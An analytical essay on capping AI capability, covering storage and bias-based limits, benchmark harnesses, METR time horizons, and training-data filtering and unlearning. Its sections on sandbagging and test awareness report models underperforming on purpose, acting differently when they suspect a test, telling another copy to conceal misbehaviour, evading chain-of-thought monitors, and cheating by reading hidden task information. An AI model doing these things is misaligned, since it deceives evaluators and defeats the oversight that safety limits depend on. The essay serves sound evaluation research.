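The 2018 paper also confuses gigabits, normally written "Gb", with gigabytes, written "GB", which are eight times as large. It puts the price of hard drives at $0.05 per Gb and concludes that 10^15 bits, the upper estimate of the brain's storage, would cost about $50,000. But the source it cites gives the price per gigabyte, and 10^15 bits is 125,000 gigabytes, so the cost would be about $6,250. The Wikipedia figure is presumably in gigabytes too, and the limit is best read the same way.

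| Item | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Store that Turing thought practicable in 1950 | 10^7 | 1.25 megabytes |
| The most Turing expected the imitation game to need | 10^9 | 125 megabytes |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition, by Turing's figure | 2 × 10^9 | 250 megabytes |
| Model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each | 3.2 × 10^10 | 4 gigabytes |
| Trazzi and Yampolskiy's limit, read as gigabytes | 8 × 10^10 | 10 gigabytes |
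| LLaMa-3.1-405B at 16 bits per parameter | 6.5 × 10^12 | 810 gigabytes |
| Brain, upper estimate | 10^15 | 125 terabytes |

Both papers suggest going much lower than 10 gigabytes and cite Turing for the view that 10^7 bits would be a practical capacity for passing the test. This misreads Turing, who wrote only that engineers could build a store of that size with the techniques of the day. He would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 bits, a hundred times as much, at least when played against a blind man.

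A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes, well within the limit, which would allow up to 20 billion such parameters. If the limit was meant to be in gigabits, it would be 1.25 gigabytes, and the same model would be more than three times the limit. LLaMa-3.1-405B would exceed the limit on either reading, since it needs more than 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. The limit would therefore exclude a model that can pass for a person in a short typed conversation, although passing doesn't make it superintelligent.

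Among models under a storage limit, size is a poor guide to ability. Training does not change how much storage a model takes up, though before training its parameters are random and it can do nothing useful. The limit caps how much information a model can contain, but developers could still fit more ability into the same space by finding better ways to train small models. A machine could also look things up online instead of storing them, so a storage limit would need to come with a limit on outside access.

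### Restrictions in software

Trazzi and Yampolskiy also propose to stop the AI from improving itself, either by building in a rule against rewriting its own code or by encrypting the code. Even if such a ban held, the AI might persuade people to change the code for it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy reply that a machine of at most human intelligence would lack the "social manipulation superpowers" to do this. But ordinary people often talk one another into bad decisions. The reply also assumes that the other limits have already kept the AI at human level.

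To limit the machine's reasoning, they suggest giving it human cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. They hope that suitable biases would make an AI less capable and more cautious. In the Linda problem, for instance, people judge it more likely that a woman is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Some biases are useful. A person who avoids anyone who looks ill will often be wrong about the danger, but these mistakes do less harm than catching a disease.

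The 2018 paper lists 14 biases that might help, including a preference for the status quo, a reluctance to offend and a tendency to use objects only in the usual way. It explains each in a sentence or so and does not test any of them in a machine. The 2020 version drops the list.

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or how much it will cost. Trazzi and Yampolskiy say that an AI with this bias would be unable to plan a takeover successfully. The bias might well make the plan fail, but people who underestimate difficulties are also more likely to start projects they should leave alone. An overconfident AI could do a lot of harm by attempting a takeover that a better planner would have recognised as hopeless. It would also be bad at planning the work people wanted it to do.

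Confirmation bias leads people to favour evidence for what they already believe. According to the paper, an AI with this bias would keep confirming that helping humans is useful. This would work only if the AI already believed it. If its developers had accidentally given it a harmful belief instead, the same bias would make that belief harder to correct.

The spotlight effect makes people overestimate how many others are watching them. An AI that always thought it was being watched might behave equally well under high and low supervision. This is one of the better ideas on the list because it addresses what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. But the same paper suggests keeping the AI unaware that it is being observed. Designers could hardly do both, because an AI that doesn't know anyone is watching can't overestimate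 how many people are.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some of these biases can lead to irrational behaviour. They acknowledge that their approach assumes the first AGI will use neural networks to emulate the parts of a human brain. Today's language models are neural networks, but they don't copy the brain this way, so the limits don't carry over directly. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also say that a ban on self-improvement may be very difficult to achieve and may conflict with corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. A machine this constrained might not be generally intelligent, and even if it were, nobody could turn the design into a safe superintelligence.

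### Is human level too hard to specify?

An AI can match human limits only if somebody can say what they are. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that a complete description would be at least as hard to produce as a machine that passes the Turing test. Their argument has five steps:

1. An AI problem is any problem that all human minds taken together could solve.
2. The Turing test is AI-complete. It is an AI problem itself, and any other AI problem can quickly be turned into a question for the test.
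3. A complete description of human limits would tell us which questions a person can answer in a given time, and which answers people are likely to give.
4. A machine with this description could pass the Turing test by giving those likely answers.
5. Describing human limits completely is therefore AI-hard, meaning at least as hard as an AI-complete problem.

"Quickly" here means that the number of steps in the conversion grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem.

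If we accept the first three steps, the rest follows. But the third requires a prediction of every human answer, and an inhibitor needs only maximum values. We don't need to know what people would say about a poem to know that nobody multiplies two ten-digit numbers in a second. Trazzi and Yampolskiy seem to accept this in practice, because they then say that specific maxima can be recommended even though the precise limits of human cognition are unknown. In the 2020 version, they ask researchers to collect measurements of human limits in a shared dataset, which is a large but ordinary job.

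The second step is also doubtful. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy defends it by imagining a function, HumanBest, which can do anything that any human mind can do. For every problem HumanBest can solve, a judge could type the problem as a question and expect the solution as the answer. Yampolskiy also defines HumanAverage, which gives the average human decision, but his proof relies on HumanBest.

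A witness in the Turing test only has to seem like one person, and no person can do everything that humanity can. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet and the witness replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." This answer is convincing, and a machine could decline other difficult questions in the same way and still pass. A pass therefore doesn't prove that the machine can solve every AI problem. If the judge insists on answers worthy of HumanBest, the game no longer tests whether a machine can pass for an ordinary person.

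Trazzi and Yampolskiy put this argument under the heading "Avoiding Superintelligence requires Superintelligence", but it shows at most that a complete description of human limits would take the combined abilities of humanity, and a safety limit doesn't need a complete description.

A dataset of human limits could also help machines hide greater abilities. Yampolskiy considers a test that would distinguish machines from people by looking for abilities above the human range. He expects it to be easy to defeat once somebody has compiled the limitations and biases of the human mind. Designers could use the dataset to limit a system to human level, but a more capable system could use it to work out which answers would look human.

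### Which humans, and at what?

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that human-level AI and general AI are different. He imagines a company that invites you to try its new AI. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and memorise your phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that the AI is human-level and that most people can't do these things either.

Yampolskiy defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By this definition, humans are not general if some other agent could learn even one task that no human could. One of his examples, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is a device that randomly rearranges the million or so nerve fibres running from your eye to your brain. The signals would contain the same information, but LeCun says you would never learn to see as well as you do now, even if the rearrangement happened in infancy. Yampolskiy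 also lists things that narrow AI systems could do by 2020, such as predicting a person's age, gender and smoking status from an image of the retina.

His conclusion that humans aren't fully general follows from his definition of AGI as able to learn anything learnable. Some of his other conclusions depend too heavily on that definition. It makes AGI equal to superintelligence, so he infers that the transition from one to the other must be abrupt. But the definition doesn't determine how quickly engineers will get from a machine with roughly human abilities to one with far greater abilities.

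"Human level" is a difficult target because some human abilities are harder for machines to match than others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a single ranking of intelligence, with humans as an important benchmark. Moravec, whom Yampolskiy quotes, instead imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Advancing computers are like a flood that covers the lowlands first. For a machine to be at human level in every ability, the water would have to follow the shape of the land. Reducing the machine's overall computing power is more like lowering the water, so the machine might still be superhuman at arithmetic when it was hopeless at conversation.

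An average score can hide this unevenness. Suppose a typical person scores 100 on each of ten tasks. A machine that scores 50 on nine of them and 550 on the tenth also averages 100. If the tenth task is breaking into computer systems, the average doesn't show that the machine is safe. Yampolskiy similarly writes that an AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, because superiority in a few strategic domains is enough.

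Designers also have to decide which humans to use as the standard. Very few people can do research in quantum physics, so limiting a machine to average ability would rule out a useful scientific assistant. Letting it match the best human in every field would allow it more expertise than any person has ever had. Trazzi and Yampolskiy choose the average person, which is safer but gives up much of what people want from advanced AI.

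### A case for more creative machines

Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, compare artificial stupidity with an approach they call eternal creativity, which focuses on whether a system can consciously create and understand explanations rather than on how intelligent it is. They call systems that can do this Type II and all others Type I. They placed every AI that existed at the time in Type I and counted humans as the only known Type II systems.

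Under eternal creativity, developers would enhance Type I systems instead of restricting them, and would also use them to increase human creativity. They would not try to match a machine's hardware to the brain. A Type II AI would be unpredictable and impossible to control, and it would deserve rights comparable to ours. Aliman and colleagues say a ban on such systems would remove a source of useful variety without stopping malicious people from building them. They also draw on the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a superintelligence would differ from us only in speed and memory, and that technology could make up the difference.

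The point about malicious people is close to Bostrom's objection that stunting one system doesn't restrain the others. But the proposed alternative is harder to apply than a hardware limit, because an inspector can count gigabytes but has no agreed test for conscious understanding. Eternal creativity also treats every Type I system as controllable, however capable it is. An AI that hacked far better than people but had no conscious understanding of what it was doing would fall into the group that developers are supposed to enhance. Yampolskiy co-wrote both this comparison and the original proposal, and the 2020 paper presents the two approaches as a starting point for debate without choosing between them.

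## Whether a test can show that a machine stays below a limit

A level limit holds only if there are things the machine can't do, and it is hard to show that a machine can't do something. If a stranger answers you in fluent Portuguese, you know that they speak it, but if they only shrug, they may not know the language, may not have heard you, or may not want to talk. A machine that completes a task without cheating or guessing can do that task, but one that fails may still be able to do it.

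The Turing test is especially bad at setting an upper bound, because a merely human-like machine and a far more capable one can produce the same transcript. When Turing's witness takes half a minute over a sum and gets it wrong by 100, a judge can't tell whether the witness could have answered correctly in a millionth of a second. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise. The odds that the witness is the far more capable machine change as follows:

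odds after the test = odds before the test × P(transcript | far more capable) / P(transcript | human-like)

P(transcript | far more capable) is the probability that a far more capable machine would produce this transcript. If both machines are equally likely to produce it, the fraction equals 1 and the judge learns nothing from the transcript about which machine produced it.

Repeating a test can show that a machine rarely succeeds, provided that the machine is trying to succeed. A machine with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail 300 times in a row only about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. After 300 failures, a tester can therefore be fairly confident that the chance of success is below 1 per cent. But if users then make a million attempts, a chance just below 1 per cent could still produce nearly 10,000 successes. The result also applies to users only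 if they work under the same conditions as the testers.

### Elicitation and harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, and it may give the model tools, memory or repeated attempts.

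The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacted long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

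| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A law banning the release of any model that scored above 80 per cent would allow Astra at all six settings with the Standard harness and ban it at all six with the Provider Adapter. The best run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for the best Standard run, so higher spending doesn't explain the higher scores. More reasoning doesn't always raise the score. With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort.

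OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI wanted a better score for its own model, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support the claim that these settings strongly affect scores.

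Mixing harnesses also distorts comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. Astra scored eight times as much as Sol on the Standard harness, but the ratio between the mismatched figures is nearly thirteen.

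ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers because it treats them alike. To check that a model stays below a limit, however, testers need the strongest harness that anyone is likely to use. In another of ARC Prize's experiments, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote map readers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize rightly attributes those results to the model and its tools together, but a user would have both. Better harnesses may also appear after a model's release, so a model could pass its test and later exceed the limit with its parameters unchanged.

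Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check whether it had enough tokens to finish. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, but after a release, thousands of users may spend months looking for better ways to use the same model.

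### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

Better elicitation may not be enough if a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied this problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models and trained some of them to do badly under certain conditions. Another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Examining the models' internal workings seemed more promising than examining their answers, but neither method was dependable.

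After extra training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models consistently performed at their full ability. Some of the honest models also improved, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

That ambiguity is a problem for catching a dishonest model, but it matters much less for enforcing a level limit. If training on one demonstration is enough to take a model over the limit, regulators should probably treat it as over the limit already, whether the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. The study's main weakness is that people had trained the models to sandbag. A model that began sandbagging without such training might be easier or harder to detect.

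A model that sandbags only during tests also has to recognise them. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. In their tests, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that greater awareness of testing reduced covert actions and less awareness increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when models aren't being tested.

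That experiment measured how models behave, and awareness of being tested may have less effect on tests of what they can do. People usually know when they are taking an exam, and most try harder because of it. Awareness lowers a score only if the model has some reason to look weak. A level limit could give it one, because the developer might withhold or retrain a model that scores high.

METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, but said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid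 detection. Like a low score, a clean record would then be ambiguous.

Later models seem to recognise tests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on OpenAI's safety report for two newer models, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The blogger concludes that future versions will always know when they are in a test unless OpenAI changes course, but two models are too few to support "always". The commentary also suggests possible sandbagging because scores on some biology tests fell slightly, but it offers no direct evidence, and a small fall can have many innocent causes.

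### Time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. It isn't the length of time the model can work unsupervised. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

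To find the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h the model's 50 per cent horizon and b a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks that take people two and a half hours, and on 25 per cent of those that take 30 hours. A 10-hour horizon is therefore not a 10-hour ceiling. To reduce the chance of success to 1 per cent in this example, a task would have to take a person 990 hours.

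A real model's success rate varies more between tasks of similar length than the curve suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An inspector therefore can't assume that all two-hour tasks are equally hard for a model, or that the model will eventually solve each one if it tries enough times.

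The method also becomes unreliable when a model solves nearly all the tasks, because there are too few failures to determine where the curve should fall, and a wide range of horizons will fit the results almost equally well. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that people should take METR's warnings about noise seriously. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

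The result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same harness. In some runs, Sol obtained information that the task was supposed to hide. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

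| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

If the legal limit were 24 hours, Sol would be below it by the usual method and above it by the other two. Even the usual method doesn't show that Sol is below the limit, since its confidence interval extends to 40 hours. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate a model that could also have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with a solution it didn't produce. If METR leaves these runs out, it has no data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time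 work.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to review and approve the report before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An enforceable limit would need an inspector who didn't depend on the developer for evidence or permission to publish.

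### Changing the yardstick

A model's estimated time horizon can change even when the model stays the same. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimates rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and 11 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 (METR, 2026). A law that set a limit such as 10 hours would have to name the exact set of tasks, and a model near the limit might become legal or illegal when METR revised them.

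The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful human attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could correspond to anything from about 7 to 37 hours.

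The doubling time, meaning how long it takes for the best models' horizon to double, was much steadier. It moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the reanalysis. If METR overestimates every horizon by the same factor c, then

(c × h₂) / (c × h₁) = h₂ / h₁

and the error disappears from the growth rate. METR's data are for this reason better suited to checking a rate limit than a level limit. The advantage isn't complete, because the new tasks of January 2026 shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. ErnestScribbler also points out that the doubling time would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data can't rule out. And because a growth rate needs measurements of several models over a period of months, an inspector would learn of a violation only after the event.

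METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says the abilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, says METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

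Longer tasks raise the measurement ceiling only temporarily. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, so a set of tasks ten times as long would last METR about a year. It would also be expensive, because each human expert would need 160 hours instead of 16, or four working weeks, to attempt one task.

Models did much worse on the tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest where today's models are weak, but they are open to the same doubts as any other failure. A better harness might improve the designs, and someone has to decide what counts as useful.

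### Tests and real work

Test scores can also make a model look more capable than it is at ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its coding agents succeeded on their own at 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that take people two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents therefore had roughly even odds of completing real research tasks that take people a few hours, compared with tasks of about a week on METR's tests.

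Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, blames the choice of tests, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

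Naam makes a good case against using METR's horizons to predict when machines will replace researchers. But workplace data have a different drawback when used to check a safety limit, because an average across many kinds of work can hide one exceptional skill. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models. A model may also be much better at breaking into computer systems than at general office work, because success at breaking in is easy to check. Staff who use a model for their own jobs have no particular reason to test whether it can do this.

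### The argument from computability

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that perfect containment is impossible applies to any general method of checking programs, including methods that analyse a program without running it. They define a decision procedure as one that always finishes and always gives the right answer. Their proof takes an arbitrary program, which can't hurt anyone by itself because it runs in isolation, and adds a harmful step to the end. That step runs only if the program before it stops, so a procedure that predicts the harm would have to determine whether the program stops, and no procedure can always do this.

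To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can imitate any other computer and can do at least one harmful thing. No procedure could then predict, for every possible state of the world, whether the machine would do harm. They also cite Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program displays superintelligence, so we might not even know when it had arrived.

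Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a program computes over all possible inputs, with unlimited time. It doesn't cover the size of the program, which anyone can measure, or what the program does with a particular input in its first million steps, which anyone can find out by running it that long. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to limits on storage or running time, or to tests on a fixed list of tasks with a time limit.

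A finite check can still be impossible in practice. If a model accepts 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has 10^2500 possible inputs of that length. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, so exhaustive testing is impractical even when the halting problem doesn't apply.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write the most symbols possible for their size before stopping. No general procedure can identify them. In 2016 the record for programs with five states (roughly, internal settings) was 4,098 symbols, written in 47,176,870 steps. About 40 rival programs seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved all the remaining cases and proved that the record was the maximum. The general problem is still unsolvable, but people solved this part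 of it by studying particular programs one at a time.

Designers can build a system so that the proof is simple. For example, they can run any program, however obscure, inside another that switches it off after a million steps. They don't need to understand the inner program to prove that the combination will stop.

Alfonseca and colleagues discuss formal verification, which means using mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended. Engineers already apply it to safety-critical systems such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reject it for superintelligence because it works only for very restricted programs and inputs, while a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need to respond to the whole state of the world. Their objection concerns the loss of usefulness, much like Bostrom's point that stunting makes a system less useful. Someone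 who wants an inhibitor has already accepted some of that loss, and might accept a restricted machine if it came with a proof.

They also concede that people run billions of ordinary programs without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that a phone app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligent machine that learns and adapts. Their doubt is reasonable, because our confidence in phone apps comes from long experience with programs of modest abilities.

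The harder problem for a verifier is deciding what to prove. "This program stops within a million steps" and "this program occupies less than 10 gigabytes" have exact meanings, but stating "this program can't talk its operator into a bad decision" exactly would require a mathematical description of the operator. A designer can therefore prove that a machine respects a limit on memory or running time. Both are only rough measures of intelligence, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do.

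## Keeping particular abilities out of a model

Nobody can yet measure a machine's general intelligence well enough to cap it reliably, but a narrower limit might be enough for some dangers. A developer can try to build a model that is capable in general but lacks knowledge of one dangerous subject, such as how to make a biological weapon. If this works, a jailbreak can't extract that knowledge, as it could from a model that has it but refuses to share it.

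Developers have three main ways to keep an ability out of a model. They can filter the training data to remove material on the relevant subject. They can train on everything and then change the parameters to remove the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Or they can adjust the parameters before release so that later training on the subject has little effect.

The choice matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can't recall such a model or put a classifier in front of it, and users can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). An important test of any removal is therefore how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the ability.

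### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filtering was meant to remove facts about virology, genetic engineering and similar subjects that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They drew up a blocklist of technical terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. Their strong filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed about 8 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in the final stage. A weaker filter used a small classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

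The usual test of this knowledge is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions. A model without the knowledge can score 46 per cent by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension.

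The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using up to 10,000 training steps (rounds of adjusting the parameters) and about 305 million tokens of relevant text. The models were still substantially resistant, whereas protections added after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material.

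Resisting an attack that used 305 million tokens is less impressive given that the original training used 550 billion, about 1,800 times as many. The whole attack took around 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, but they expect good data to be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost their creators more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

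The filter gave little protection when the prompt contained the missing facts. On 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even with the abstract, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, gives the same warning about models that can search online.

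O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could find the passage without the model's help. This is a good reply when the answer is in a single abstract, but it is less reassuring when a model can find and combine hundreds of papers, which few people have the time or training to do.

The researchers also tried mixing false biology into the training data, thinking that a misinformed model would be harder to teach than an ignorant one. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit patterns in the questions.

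Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing scores 25 per cent, the share of the model's advantage over guessing that the filter removed was

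(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

or one third. The filtered model did not do significantly worse on any of the harmless tests, which included general knowledge, chemistry and biology, and programming. But the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to lose, and the filter left two thirds of it in place. Chen and colleagues left the effects of fine-tuning and of facts in the prompt to future work.

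Their results also show that choosing a filter is hard. A classifier built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at sorting artificial examples of harmful and harmless text. But when the team added it as a second check on the real data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much companies rely on filtering. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

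### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from training data rather than whole documents. If an article about growing vegetables in water mentions salmonella in one sentence, a document filter has to discard the whole article or keep the sentence. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology. Their most effective version replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it.

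They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as a loss of compute efficiency. For the largest model,

L_filtered(C) = L_unfiltered(C / 7000)

where L is the error in predicting medical text and C the training compute. The filtered model therefore predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents gave a factor of about 30. Both factors increased with the size of the model.

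The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than an unfiltered model at biology but no worse at other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Their written answers to medical questions were at least ten times less likely to be correct, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Token filtering was also harder to undo than unlearning. Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much medical text to retrain the largest model to an unfiltered model's level after token filtering as after RMU, one of the strongest unlearning methods. However, larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training.

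Rathi and Radford warn that the benefits of scale might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that get past the filter, or from a few that a search tool puts in its prompt. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens, and small increases in that rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter can compensate for these errors, but it also removes more harmless text and makes the model worse at everything else.

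### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering requires a developer to train a model from scratch, which is expensive if the model already exists. Unlearning starts from the finished model and uses two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain. Many methods adjust the parameters to minimise

total loss = suppression loss + λ × retention loss

The suppression loss is high when the model still gives the unwanted answers, and the retention loss is high when its other abilities get worse. The number λ is the weight the developer gives to keeping those abilities. RMU, for example, pushes the model's internal representation of forbidden text towards a random pattern while leaving its representation of other text roughly unchanged.

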